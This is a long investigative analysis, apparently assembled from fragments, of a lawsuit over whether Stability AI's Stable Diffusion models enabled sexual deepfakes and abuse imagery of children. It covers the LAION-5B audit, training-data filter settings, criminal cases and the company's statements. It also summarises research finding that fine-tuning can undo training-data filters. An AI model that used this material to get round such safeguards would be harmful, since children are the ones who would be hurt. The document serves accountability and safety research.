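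Release posts and model documentation are good evidence of what changed and when, because Stability AI wrote them at the time and had little reason to falsely report loosening a filter. They are much weaker evidence of motive. The company could have published the same post whether it wanted its users back at any cost or wanted to fix its pictures of people, and it may have had both motives, as businesses responding to complaints usually do. Its own words are good evidence that it loosened the filter because of its users, but the claim that it knowingly accepted more danger to children in exchange for growth needs evidence from inside the company.

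### The "next release" and the later models

The plaintiffs' lawyers most likely mean version 2.1 by "next release", since no other release fits as well. It came directly after the version they describe as safer, and Stability AI loosened the filter in 2.1 after complaints, which matches CyberScoop's description of the alleged rollback.

Some doubt remains because the "more recent releases" in Michigan Public's account may include XL. Researchers cited by Michigan Public found that version 2 was much less popular than the models before and after it. If they counted 2.1 as part of version 2, loosening the filter did not bring the users back. The figures of 0.1 and 0.98 apply only to version 2, so the lawyers will need other evidence if they mean XL or a later release.

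The company's public statements about those later models are much vaguer. XL 1.0 came out two weeks after Brooks testified. His statement about filtering covers XL 1.0, and versions 3 and 3.5, if Stability AI developed them alone, as the company says of everything since it took over. But "we apply filters on training data" would be true of both versions 2.0 and 2.1, which had very different settings. Without a threshold or some test of what the filter removed, outsiders can't tell from such a statement whether XL was closer to 2.0 or 2.1, or whether the company used a different method.

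Brooks wrote that Stability AI's other safeguards included filters that blocked unsafe prompts and unsafe generated images "on Stability AI applications and APIs", meaning its own apps and the service through which other developers send requests to its servers. Those filters do not cover downloaded copies of the models.

The licence changed more visibly. Stable Diffusion XL kept version 2's licence, but Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 3.5 under its own community licence, under which larger businesses must pay. The company still forbids unlawful and exploitative use, and its acceptable-use policy now explicitly prohibits CSAM.

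Version 3.5 is the newest family of open image models featured on Stability AI's 2026 news page, which advertises a variant adapted to run twice as fast on NVIDIA graphics cards with 40% less memory. The official downloads of versions 2.0 and 2.1 are no longer on Hugging Face. Users who noticed could not find out why and soon began sharing links to copies. Microsoft's page lists version 2.1 as "generally available".

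## What research found in the training data and the models' output

In late 2023, a Stanford University researcher searched LAION-5B for CSAM and reported finding many hundreds of known abuse images (Thiel, 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*). This is the best public evidence for the allegation that Stability AI trained early models on CSAM. Other researchers have since compared how much sexual content people make with each version of Stable Diffusion, and tested whether filtering the training data still protects a model once other people can retrain it.

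### How the Stanford audit worked

LAION, a non-profit organisation, built the list from a public archive of web pages, keeping about 5.85 billion links to images whose captions seemed to match them. Developers use the links to download the images themselves. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) wrote in *LAION-5B* that they had used an automated filter against illegal images. They deliberately kept lawful sexual images. Their detector flagged about 3% of all images as unsafe, and each entry came with a score so that users could exclude them.

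David Thiel, then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, started the audit in September 2023 after a tip from another AI researcher. His team could not legally look at suspected images, so it sent links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches an image, computes its digital fingerprint and compares it with those of known CSAM. The team passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff are allowed to view such images and could remove false matches.

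The team then used confirmed matches to look for similar entries. Because PhotoDNA recognises only images already catalogued, the researchers also ran a detection program from Thorn, a child-safety group, and sent its most suspicious results to Canada. NCMEC supplied another database of fingerprints to compare with those in LAION's files.

According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* (2023), the audit found 3,226 suspected items, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reports that some of the 1,008 were repeats and that the team had examined more than 32 million entries. Those entries were only about half of one percent of the list, but the researchers had picked the ones most likely to be illegal, so multiplying the count by 200 would greatly overstate the total. Thiel told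 Hendrix in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (2023) that about 30% of the links they checked were already dead, and guessed that the true number was two to five times what they had found.

LAION (2023) withdrew the list on December 19, the day before Thiel published. It later complained that it had learned of the findings from a reporter, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months.

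LAION (2024) checked the original list against more than 16 million fingerprints from child-protection groups, along with Thiel's own, and found 2,236 matches, including the 1,008. It called this a strict upper limit and said claims of many thousands were therefore wrong. On August 30, 2024, it released a cleaned list of about 5.5 billion links. It had deleted tens of millions of other links along with the illegal ones, because otherwise anyone with an old copy could have compared the two versions and obtained a directory of abuse images.

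The limit covers only images that child-protection groups had catalogued by July 2024, so it is less strict than it sounds. LAION also argued that more than half of the 2,236 links were probably dead. That would reduce what someone could download from the list today, but developers who trained a model in 2022 would have received whatever the links led to then.

Thiel thought the models were a bigger problem than the list. He recommended that platforms stop distributing models based on version 1.5 unless someone had added safety measures. Runway had removed version 1.5 from Hugging Face by September 2024, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024).

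### From the list to the models

The Stanford Internet Observatory's online summary, *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, describes the models as "trained directly on CSAM". Thiel is more careful in the abstract, writing that developers used "parts of" LAION-5B for Stable Diffusion and presenting the study as an attempt to measure what role CSAM may have played. Thiel audited the LAION-5B list and did not examine the pictures that Stability AI and its partners had downloaded from it.

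LAION's 2024 check narrows that gap, because LAION counted the matches separately for each part of the list.

| Part of LAION-5B | Links | Matches with Stanford's fingerprints | Matches with the Canadian centre's fingerprints |
|---|---|---|---|
| English captions | 2.32 billion | 788 | 459 |
| Other languages | 2.26 billion | 487 | 390 |
| Language unclear | 1.27 billion | 439 | 280 |

(The last two columns overlap, so adding them would count some links twice.)

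Schuhmann and colleagues recorded in 2022 that the developers of Stable Diffusion used the English part, along with smaller selections of high-resolution and attractive images. Not all of the 788 matches are confirmed CSAM, because Stanford's fingerprints included suspected images. Still, developers who downloaded a random tenth of the English part would have picked up about 79 of those links, and it would be surprising if none had worked in 2022. Version 1 very probably learned from at least a few illegal images, but someone would have to check the developers' own copy of the data to be certain.

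Stability AI responded to the audit by telling 404 Media that it had trained its models on "a filtered subset" of LAION-5B, and that Runway had released version 1.5. Its point about filtering is a good one for version 2. Nearly all the CSAM matches scored above 0.99 on LAION's scale for sexual content, and Stability AI filtered its data using a similar LAION scale. The threshold of 0.1 in version 2.0 would have excluded practically all of the matches, and the much looser threshold of 0.98 in version 2.1 should still have excluded most.

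These scores are biased because Thiel's team looked first at high-scoring entries. Thiel also gave LAION the fingerprints of 92 items that scored below 0.95, some of which the looser filter could have let through. But LAION compared the Canadian fingerprints with the whole list and still found the matches concentrated among the highest scores.

For version 1, "filtered" is hard to reconcile with Thiel's account. He told Hendrix that the developers had trained the first models on a broad cross-section of the list, including everything that LAION had scored as unsafe. *Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation* (2023) notes that all the official versions from 1.4 to 2.1 used LAION-5B or parts of it, but the allegation about CSAM is much stronger for the first of them than for the later ones.

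### Who could have known in August 2022

According to CyberScoop, the plaintiffs also allege that Stability AI knew about the CSAM when it released version 1.0. The audit came 16 months after that release, so it cannot show that the company knew at the time.

The most prominent early warning concerned LAION-400M, a smaller predecessor of LAION-5B. *Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021) reported that searching the dataset in September 2021 for innocent words connected with women brought up pornography, including rape scenes. The paper called some of the data "outright illegal", giving images of sexual abuse and rape as examples, but did not count images of children. It also warned that a model might memorise and reproduce an illegal picture.

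LAION's staff were aware of the risk. Richard Vencu, its lead engineer, wrote in a public chat in 2021 that they had tried to remove child sexual abuse images but "there's no guarantee all of them are out". In August 2022, the month version 1 came out, someone reported an entry with a caption that seemed to relate to paedophilia. A LAION engineer replied seven months later that the link was dead and they had removed it anyway. Developers were flagging some of the images in online forums from April 2023, according to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023). Stability AI had already released versions 1 and 2 by then.

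None of these warnings was addressed to Stability AI, and none proves that anyone there read it. But 404 Media reported that Stability AI had funded the development of LAION-5B, which makes it more plausible that its staff followed the discussion.

However, after the researcher who tipped off Thiel raised the matter publicly, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, wrote that people had spent a lot of time and energy looking for CSAM and had found none. Thiel said the problem was known "to some degree" in the community but that all the evidence had been anecdotal. A developer who came across such an image could not legally look for more.

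The public record supports the claim that Stability AI had reason to suspect there was CSAM in its training data much better than the claim that it knew. Suspicion might still count against the company, because a check was possible. Thiel said that LAION could have filtered out all known CSAM while building its list if it had worked with a child-safety organisation. Stability AI could presumably have arranged the same check on the pictures used for training.

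Stability AI responded to the audit in the press on December 20, 2023, so it cannot claim to have been unaware of the findings after that date. The acquaintance in Tennessee made at least some of his images almost two years later.

### How a model combines what it has learned

The plaintiffs argue that a model can produce CSAM without having seen any, and researchers agree that this is possible.

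*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) splits the US legal definition of CSAM into two concepts, a person under 18 and sexually explicit conduct. If developers remove only images containing both, a model can still learn one concept from ordinary pictures of children and the other from sexual pictures of adults, then combine them. To prevent that, developers have to remove at least one of the two concepts from the data altogether. Child-safety groups recommend keeping children out of any dataset that includes adult sexual content, and OpenAI, Meta and Google are among the companies that have pledged to follow such recommendations.

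It is unknown how much the illegal images affected the models' output. The 1,008 confirmed items are about one in every 5.8 million entries in the dataset. In a report quoted by 404 Media, Thiel wrote that their presence may not have drastically changed the output beyond what the model could produce by combining concepts, though it "likely does still exert influence". Thiel was more concerned about repeated copies, which could teach a model what a particular victim looks like. Testing the effect directly would require training one model with the illegal images and another without them, which almost nobody could do lawfully.

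The allegation about CSAM in the training data is weaker as an explanation of what happened to the three Tennessee teenagers, because the acquaintance altered ordinary photographs of them, and a model could have done that without being trained on CSAM. Any CSAM in the training data most directly wronged the children in those older images, who are not plaintiffs here. But if a model can make such images without training on CSAM, Stability AI would remain exposed even if it could prove that its data contained none, because it trained version 1 on large amounts of adult sexual content as well as on pictures of children.

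### Sexual content by version

For its account of the alleged rollback, Michigan Public relied on *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a preprint by researchers at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, MIT and other institutions. The preprint mostly covers video generators, but it uses Stable Diffusion as a test of whether filtering works.

Michigan Public described the finding as being about the models' "outputs". The researchers searched a popular website where people share modified models and the images they make, and counted the results for three sexual search terms and the modified models that had a sexual tag. They did not generate any pictures with Stable Diffusion or judge whether pictures were sexual.

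| | Version 1 | Version 2 | XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results for the three terms | More than 179,345 | 128 | More than 300,000 |
| Modified models with a sexual tag | 37,075 | 186 | 19,015 |
| Sexual models for each non-sexual one | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Sexual share of all modified models (calculated) | 33% | 17% | 41% |
| All modified models (calculated) | About 113,000 | About 1,100 | About 47,000 |

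The last two rows follow from the two above them. The website stops counting at 100,000 results per search, so the real differences in the first row are probably larger than shown.

Version 2 was unpopular. People had shared roughly a hundred times as many modified models based on version 1, and more than 40 times as many based on XL. The number of sexual models fell by a factor of 200 between versions 1 and 2, but their share of all modified models only halved. Most of the fall therefore came from people making fewer modified models of any kind. The filter may have caused that as well, since people who want one model for everything would avoid one that draws bodies badly. The new text encoder, which upset users for other reasons, may also have caused it. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that changes in the models' design or in users' tastes may have contributed.

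The researchers' search terms for version 2 included 2.1, and versions 2.0 and 2.1 together produced only 128 results. If Stability AI loosened the filter in 2.1 to win users back, it failed. Very little of any harm that came from 2.1 shows up on this website.

The large increase came with XL, more than seven months later. Kamachee and colleagues write that Stability AI "appears to have reverted" to training on sexual content for that model. They had no direct evidence, because XL's technical report gives no details about such content in the training data. They seem to have inferred the change mainly from how people used XL. If so, the usage figures can't also prove that a change in the filter caused that usage.

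In tests of the models' output, however, the newest versions were the safest. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024) compared three versions on the same prompts and gave their images an average "unsafe" score of 0.209 for version 1.5, 0.144 for 2.1 and 0.113 for XL, the safest of the three by that measure. The study attributes the improvement to different levels of filtering. *When Image Generation Goes Wrong* (2024) tested a wider range of Stable Diffusion models and their modified versions, and found that the newest, version 3, was the safest. Version 3 was still not very safe, and on average only 35.5% of the images from all the models avoided every category of harmful content.

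These results are compatible with the preprint's because the output tests mostly measure what a model does as released, while the website's figures largely reflect what people did after modifying it. XL could be less likely to produce a sexual image by default and still be a better starting point for someone who wants a lot of them, if only because it produces better pictures. That pattern would weaken the claim that Stability AI simply removed its safeguards, but support the broader claim that the company released a model that other people could easily turn to this use. People did use it this way. XL and the earlier Stable Diffusion models together account for 42.4% of one category of fake sexual images that *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) traced on a single forum.

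The preprint does not measure CSAM. For legal and ethical reasons, its researchers did not look for sexual images made without consent. They used sexual content in general as a rough proxy, but much of that content may be lawful images of fictional adults, or cartoons.

It is also weak evidence of motive. The researchers quote three posts from Reddit, including one whose author thought people had abandoned version 2.0 because it couldn't generate sexual content. This fits what Annika Martin, the plaintiffs' lawyer, has said about why users left. But three posts are a small sample, and XL's popularity after its release can't show why Stability AI trained it as it did.

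### Whether the filter would have held

In their argument about the rollback, the plaintiffs assume that a model with version 2's safeguards would have protected people. Whether it would have depends partly on what happens when somebody fine-tunes a filtered model.

Kamachee and colleagues think filtering helps even though it can be undone, because it forces people to add an ability the model lacks, and many people who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers with few technical skills. The researchers compare this with online piracy, where removing links from search results reportedly raised legal sales by 11% to 14%, although determined people could still find pirated copies.

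*AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) also reports that carefully selecting training data makes models harder to tamper with, though fine-tuning can still undo this protection. Both papers rely on experiments on language models by O'Brien and colleagues (2025), and the results may not apply to image models.

Creţu and colleagues ran a more relevant experiment, using image models. They filtered images of children out of the training data, rather than sexual content, because "child" is easier to define. They could not lawfully test whether the models could produce CSAM, so they tested for images of a child wearing glasses instead. The filter had failed if a model trained on the filtered data could still produce such an image.

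The researchers first had difficulty detecting children in the images. The best of the more than 20 automatic methods they tried detected 94% of them. In a collection of billions of images, the remaining 6% would amount to millions of pictures. The researchers then trained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data and asked people to judge the results.

The researchers measured protection by the number of attempts a person would need. If each attempt succeeds with probability *r*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*. Suppose, in an invented example, that a filter cuts *r* from 50% to 20%. Five attempts without the filter give a 97% chance of at least one success, and 14 attempts with it give about 96%. The filter more than halves the success rate per attempt, but the person needs only nine more attempts to have about the same chance of success,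 and each may take a few seconds.

The actual results were similar. The filtered models needed at most 12 attempts to produce a child wearing glasses with high probability, although the children looked at least six years older than those from unfiltered models. After the researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on a small set of ordinary pictures of children, the models needed about as many attempts as the unfiltered ones, and the age difference shrank to two years. Fine-tuning could restore the missing concept even when the original filter had been perfect.

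Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering images of children out of training data gives hosted models limited protection and open-weight models none. The filtering also made the models worse at harmless requests, such as those for pictures of playgrounds.

Their experiment did not test version 2, whose filter removed sexual images and left children in. Restoring sexual content could be harder or easier than restoring children. Other researchers cited by Creţu and colleagues did get sexually explicit images out of version 2 despite the filter, and the 186 sexual models in the preprint suggest that people could adapt it when they wanted to. The low number does not prove that the filter would have stopped everyone else. Version 1 was free and needed less work, so few people had any reason to struggle with version 2. Nobody knows how many would have made the effort if there had been no alternative.

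Newer methods may be harder to undo. Kamachee and colleagues describe a 2025 technique that suppresses sexual content after training. It withstood up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on sexual images, and the model could still learn from harmless ones. Most techniques of this kind are fragile, however, and Stability AI could not have used this one in 2022.

The argument about deterring unskilled people also fits the Tennessee case poorly. The acquaintance used an app and probably never handled a model file. The app's developer would have had to do the extra work only once to serve every customer, and had a commercial reason to do it.

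If the app ran on XL or a later model, a stricter filter would have meant that the developer had to either retrain that model or use version 1 instead. The plaintiffs could reasonably reply that either option might have made the pictures less convincing and perhaps attracted fewer customers to the app.

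## What criminal cases and app investigations show about use

Prosecutors have tied Stable Diffusion to abuse images most firmly in a Wisconsin case, where investigators found the program on the defendant's laptop. In most other cases, the public record contains only references to "AI" or a website. In the Tennessee case, for example, the people who have described it publicly have not named the app.

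### The Tennessee case as pleaded

Jane Doe 1 was friends with the acquaintance and trusted him enough to send him photographs of herself, according to Lieff Cabraser's March complaint. Other pictures appeared to come from social media. He allegedly put the altered images in a folder on Discord, a chat service, apparently with the girls' real first names and the name of their school. The other girls in the folder include the two other Tennessee plaintiffs, according to Associated Press' *Tenn. teenagers sue Musk's xAI claiming image-generator made sexually explicit images*. An investigator told Jane Doe 1 that the acquaintance had also uploaded her files to Mega, a file-sharing service, and offered them for trade in Telegram group chats with hundreds of members.

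Police caught the acquaintance because he shared the files. An Instagram user who had seen the Discord folder warned Jane Doe 1. If the acquaintance had kept the files on his phone, the girls might never have known about them.

The complaint gives a fairly detailed account of what he did with the pictures but few details about how he made them. Neither the complaint nor the news reports on it quote a police report, a charging document or a technical examination of the app.

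### United States v. Anderegg

Steven Anderegg, a software engineer from Holmen, Wisconsin, is accused of using Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of children who do not exist. In October 2023, Meta reported to NCMEC that an Instagram user had sent such images to a minor. The report then went to police in Wisconsin, who searched Anderegg's home in February 2024.

County prosecutors charged him first, and he pleaded not guilty. A federal grand jury indicted him that May on four counts: producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of minors, and sending obscene material to a child under 16. A Justice Department official told The Washington Post that it was the first case the department knew of in which a suspect had made such images entirely with AI.

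Forbes (2024) reviewed a chat in which Anderegg wrote that the images "are made with Stable Diffusion". Investigators say they found the program and his prompts on his laptop. They also say he had installed add-ons, made by other users, that made it better at producing sexual images. Nobody has tested this evidence about the model at trial, but it is far better than anything public about the Tennessee app.

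Accounts of the number of images vary. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Man Arrested for Producing, Distributing, and Possessing AI-Generated Images of Minors* refers to thousands, the Post to more than 13,000, and the appeal court to hundreds. The largest figure seems to cover every AI-made image on his devices, since The Independent reports that more than 13,000 were found there and that "many of them" were abuse material.

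The rulings so far concern the Constitution, not the software. In 2025 District Judge James Peterson dismissed the possession count, and on August 25, 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit upheld that decision in *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (Law.co, 2026). The Supreme Court held in 1969 that a person may possess obscene material at home. It later made an exception for abuse images of real children, but in 2002 it declined to treat images of wholly invented children the same way. The government conceded that Anderegg's images show no actual child, so the appeals judges considered themselves bound by these precedents. The counts for producing, distributing and sending the images still stand.

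Two of the three judges added that they would welcome new guidance from the Supreme Court. They noted research showing that a major training dataset contained hundreds of CSAM images, and suggested that demand for AI-made images might therefore affect demand for real CSAM, but wrote that the record in this case contained too little evidence to decide the point. The ruling would not protect the acquaintance in Tennessee, because he allegedly altered photographs of real girls and traded the results.

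Stability AI did not dispute that Stable Diffusion had made Anderegg's images. Ella Irwin, then its head of integrity, told Forbes that he had probably used version 1.5, which Runway had released. She was probably right about the version, since county prosecutors also named it. But Forbes reported that one of the version's two main developers worked for Stability AI, and that the company had supplied computing credits for the work. Stability AI told The Guardian that it had added safeguards since taking over development in 2022, and that it prohibits using its models "to edit or create CSAM".

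The government's lawyers wrote in a brief quoted by the Post that newer safeguards would "do little to prevent savvy offenders" from running older versions on their own computers. This supports the plaintiffs' view that the original release did lasting damage, but it also suggests that a stricter filter in later models would not have stopped a man like Anderegg.

Anderegg's case also differs from the plaintiffs'. He had a background in AI, ran the model himself and worked from written descriptions, whereas the acquaintance in Tennessee used a phone app to alter photographs. Anderegg's case is good evidence that people can make CSAM with a modified copy of Stable Diffusion, but it provides very little evidence about which models nudify apps run on.

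### Prosecutions that do not name a model

Other criminal cases rarely include this much detail. In November 2023 a judge sentenced a North Carolina man to 40 years for sexually exploiting a minor and using what Forbes calls a web-based AI tool to make CSAM. In June 2026 a federal jury in Springfield convicted a man whose computer data showed he had used "an AI image generation website", according to the U.S. Department of Justice (2026). The department's announcement gives no other details about the website.

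Prosecutors have little reason to find out whose model was behind a website. They have to prove what the defendant made, kept or sent, and a jury can usually convict him without knowing which model he used. The plaintiffs in the class action do need to establish whose model it was.

| Case | Tool described in public | Basis for the description |
|---|---|---|
| Anderegg, Wisconsin | Stable Diffusion | The program on his laptop, his own messages and his saved prompts |
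| Jane Doe 4, Wyoming | Grok | The police investigation and xAI's own report to NCMEC |
| Springfield trial, 2026 | An AI image website | Data on the defendant's computer |
| Jane Does 1–3, Tennessee | An unnamed app, linked to Grok and then to Stability AI | In March, what police told a parent; for the July claim, none made public |

The link to a specific model is strongest in two cases. Anderegg ran an open-weight model himself, so the evidence was on his laptop. Jane Doe 4's stepfather allegedly used a hosted model, and its maker saw at least one of his requests. An app that runs someone else's open-weight model on a rented server leaves no such evidence on the user's device or with the model's maker.

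### The tools that offenders choose

The broadest evidence about offenders' habits comes from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity whose analysts may lawfully view abuse images to get them taken down. According to its report *Harm without limits* (2026), open-source models "remain the tool of choice" for making CSAM with AI. Offenders can run them offline, with no limits on prompts and nobody checking the results.

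The IWF's analysts also read offenders' posts on dark web forums. On some forums, users warn each other against hosted models such as Grok because the operator might keep records and identify them, and some forums ban members who try to use such models. On one forum in December 2025, the analysts found 202 custom models for making abuse images, some trained to reproduce the faces of known victims.

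But "open-source" covers many models besides Stable Diffusion. The IWF mentions Stable Diffusion as a popular image generator alongside Midjourney, which is closed. Its count of 202 custom models is not broken down by base model. According to TechInformed, the IWF's first report on the subject, in 2023, found an "overwhelming" preference on the forums for one open-source tool but withheld its name.

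In the same 2023 report, forum users complained that the latest version of Stable Diffusion made sexual images harder to produce, which is a point in Stability AI's favour. They may have meant version 2, or XL, which had come out that July. If they meant XL, their complaints count against the idea that the company had simply returned to its earlier practices, and are consistent with the tests in which XL was the safer model as released.

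Two other organisations do name Stable Diffusion. Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's reporting line, told Forbes in March 2024 that it was among the tools "we see most frequently" in reports of AI-made CSAM, and that she had seen it cited in at least 100. NCMEC received 4,700 reports of such material in 2023, so 100 would be about 2% of a year's total. That figure is a minimum and doesn't measure Stable Diffusion's share of use, because a report may not identify any tool. In a case study published by Partnership on AI (2024), Thorn wrote that people were still generating abuse material with version 1.5 in November 2024, two years after its release. Thorn chose the model because it saw a remaining opportunity to prevent misuse.

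AI-made material is growing, but it is still a small share of the total. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports that 4,586 of the 449,298 abuse images the charity recorded in 2025, or about 1%, were AI-made. The IWF also found 3,443 AI-made videos, up from 13 the year before. In October 2026 it said it had found more AI-made abuse imagery between January and June than in all of 2025.

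The IWF counted 8,029 AI-made images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, 14% more than in 2024 (*‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high*, 2026). That implies a 2024 total of about 7,040, nearly all of it still images. If the IWF counted both years in the same way, the number of still images fell by roughly a third in 2025, and video accounted for all the growth. Stable Diffusion makes still images, so it is unlikely to be the main cause of that year's increase.

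### Nudify apps and modified models

Nudify apps require no technical skill, and many of their users have been schoolchildren. The IWF describes a 2023 case in Spain in which 11 boys had made or shared images of 20 victims aged 11 to 17. In South Korea in 2024, Telegram groups circulated thousands of deepfakes of people from more than 200 schools, universities and the military, and over 80% of those arrested were teenagers. The Tennessee case also involves classmates and ordinary photographs. The IWF does not name the model used to make the images in Spain or South Korea.

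The most direct independent support for the claim that nudify apps run on Stable Diffusion is one sentence in the 2024 Forbes article. It reports that "some easily-accessible websites" used older versions of the model for their deepfake pornography services. Forbes did not name the sites, count them or explain how it knew this. CyberScoop describes an ecosystem of nudify apps based on Stability AI's models, but it is summarising the lawsuit.

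Investigations of the apps have focused on their operators and market rather than the models they run. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudify websites in August 2024, after the sites had drawn more than 200 million visits in six months. He sued over what the operators did, so he could win without proving which model any of them used. *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson et al., 2025) examined whom 20 popular nudify websites target, what they advertise and how they take payment. Most were aimed specifically at undressing women. A site can offer the same features and accept the same cards whichever model it runs, so it is much easier to learn the market's size and character from such a survey than to learn which models the sites use.

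Researchers can identify the base model far more easily when people share modified models openly, because the uploader normally lists it. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), a University of Oxford study, found almost 35,000 models adapted to depict a particular real person across two model-sharing websites. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since November 2022, and 96% of the models depicted women. The base models included Stable Diffusion and Flux, a rival open-weight family whose developers include several of Stable Diffusion's original researchers.

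This is the best evidence that people adapt Stable Diffusion on a large scale to make likenesses of real people. It is weaker evidence about the plaintiffs' situation, because not every such model is meant for sexual images and a download does not show what somebody made. A nudify app also works differently, since it has to alter a photograph of a stranger within seconds and can't train a new model for each customer.

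### Stable Diffusion's share

None of these sources measures what share of AI-made CSAM or nudify apps depends on Stable Diffusion. The closest figure is the 42.4% in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, which covers only one category of images on one forum, with other tools accounting for the rest.

Hosted services have also become a bigger part of the problem. Michigan Public reports that fake intimate images became much more mainstream in 2025, after Google, OpenAI and xAI updated their image tools, letting users strip people down to bikinis. People then used xAI's tools to make large numbers of such pictures, some of children, and several countries opened investigations and temporarily blocked the company. When NPR tested the same request in July 2026, Google's and OpenAI's chatbots refused it, and the free version of Grok returned an error.

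Jane Doe 4's stepfather allegedly preferred Grok because it restricted him less than other models did. Offenders on the forums the IWF describes avoid Grok, but their priorities are different. Experienced offenders on the dark web care most about anonymity and will do some technical work to get it. A relative or classmate with one particular victim in mind is more likely to use whatever is already on his phone. Although the acquaintance in Tennessee traded files with strangers, he sounds more like the second type, so the forum findings are weak evidence of which app he would have picked.

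Misuse of hosted services is easier to detect than misuse of models run at home, which distorts the comparison. A company that runs a hosted service can see misuse and must report what it finds, so cases involving Grok can reach the police even if the user shares nothing. (The plaintiffs' lawyers say that 90% of xAI's reports were useless to investigators because they left out information about the user.) Someone running Stable Diffusion at home usually comes to police attention only by sending the images to somebody, as Anderegg allegedly did. The IWF warns that it cannot see models and images kept offline or shared through encrypted networks. Both Stable Diffusion and its open-weight rivals have therefore probably been used to make more abuse images than the criminal cases suggest.

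The images themselves are weak evidence of which model made them. Some files carry hidden data listing the model and software used, but the IWF notes that people can often remove it completely. Appearance is even less reliable. IWF analysts used to recognise many AI-made pictures by their polished look, but in 2025 they found that this no longer worked because so many were now grainy, badly lit and ordinary. If experts have trouble telling an AI-made picture from a photograph, they are unlikely to identify the model by eye.

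The Tennessee police may be better placed to identify the model, since they have the phone and perhaps the files as the app delivered them. If those files still contain the hidden data, it could include a model's name. But the app's developer controls that data, and could have removed it or replaced the model's name with the app's.

Without such a record, the wider evidence can only suggest how plausible the plaintiffs' claim is. Stable Diffusion was free and widely adapted, and at least some deepfake pornography sites were using it by early 2024, so the app could plausibly have used it too. But by autumn 2025, when the acquaintance made at least some of his images, the app's developer could also have chosen Flux, some other open-weight model, or a hosted service.

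## How Stability AI responded

Stability AI has not said publicly whether the Tennessee app ran on one of its models. Its only known comment on the lawsuit outside court is a short statement to NPR that defended its commitment to safety in general terms. The company has published much more about its current safeguards, but most of them cover only its own servers and its newer models.

### The statement of July 9

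Stability AI did not reply to CyberScoop, which covered the amended complaint the week the plaintiffs filed it. According to Stealth Edit Watch, a website that records changes to news articles, NPR first published its story at 1:49 p.m. Eastern time on July 9, two days after the filing, and reported that the company had not responded. By 5:27 p.m., NPR had replaced that line with a statement from the company.

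Stability AI called any suggestion that safety was not a top priority "categorically wrong". It said it had "implemented robust safeguards" and worked regularly with civil society groups and other technology companies to strengthen them. Stability AI had already used the same phrase about safeguards in its annual integrity transparency report, where it also wrote that it took its ethical responsibilities "very seriously".

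The published parts of the statement don't address the training data, the alleged rollback or the Tennessee app. Stability AI had already explained the looser filter in 2022 and told reporters in 2023 that it had trained on a filtered subset of LAION-5B. It may have repeated those answers to NPR, which quoted only two sentences and a phrase. Companies also tend to say little just after being sued, because the plaintiffs can quote their words in court. The statement and its apparent omissions are therefore poor evidence of whether the allegations are true.

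NPR kept the same statement when it updated the story on July 14, according to the version on Michigan Public's website. Stability AI does not appear to have commented publicly on the case since.

### The company's own figures

The transparency report covers Stability AI's image, video, 3D and audio models for the period from April 2024 to April 2025. Every figure in it comes from the company.

| What Stability AI counted | Figure |
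|---|---|
| Models it tested for the ability to produce CSAM | 100% |
| Models in which those tests found a problem | 0% |
| CSAM detected in training data | 0% |
| Reports it sent to NCMEC | 13 |
| Reports from users about CSAM and its models | None |

The result for training data covers only "a subset" of Stability AI's current data, and the company did not say how large that subset was. It compared the subset with fingerprints of known CSAM from Thorn and the IWF. Stability AI also filters its training data for sexual images in general. Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), a review of the first year of an industry child-safety scheme, warned that such generic filters may miss CSAM and recommended specialised tools and expert review. The risk of missing images already in the catalogues may be modest, since LAION's detector gave nearly all the known matches in its list a very high score for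 sexual content.

Other companies did find suspicious images when they searched. Thorn's progress report, *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), says Google told Thorn that it had detected CSAM in 2025 while preparing training data. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* shows that Amazon's AI services sent more than 1.1 million reports that year about potential CSAM in training datasets. Stability AI may have had cleaner data, or it may have checked too little of it to find anything. Either way, it was checking its current data, which may have little in common with the images used for version 1.

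Stability AI tested its models by red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get prohibited output from a model. The law limits what testers can do with CSAM, so they used prompts for adult nudity and sexual activity as a proxy. For Stable Diffusion 3, the company also worked with a British police unit, the Online CSEA Covert Intelligence Team, and reports that nobody could generate CSAM with the model. This is the best evidence in the document because outsiders took part, although the company itself reported the result.

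Stability AI does not say how much adult sexual content a model could produce before the company would consider it a problem. It also does not mention testing its models after fine-tuning. Offenders on the forums that the IWF monitors often use fine-tuned models, so a test that finds no problem in the original model is only partly reassuring.

The 13 reports to NCMEC are hard to interpret. US companies must report CSAM they become aware of on their own platforms and servers, but the law does not require them to look for it. As a result, the number of reports varies greatly between companies, according to NCMEC's *2023 CyberTipline Reports by Electronic Service Providers (ESP)* (2024). That list shows 329 reports from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, but does not include Stability AI. Stability AI may have found nothing in 2023, or it may not have looked very hard.

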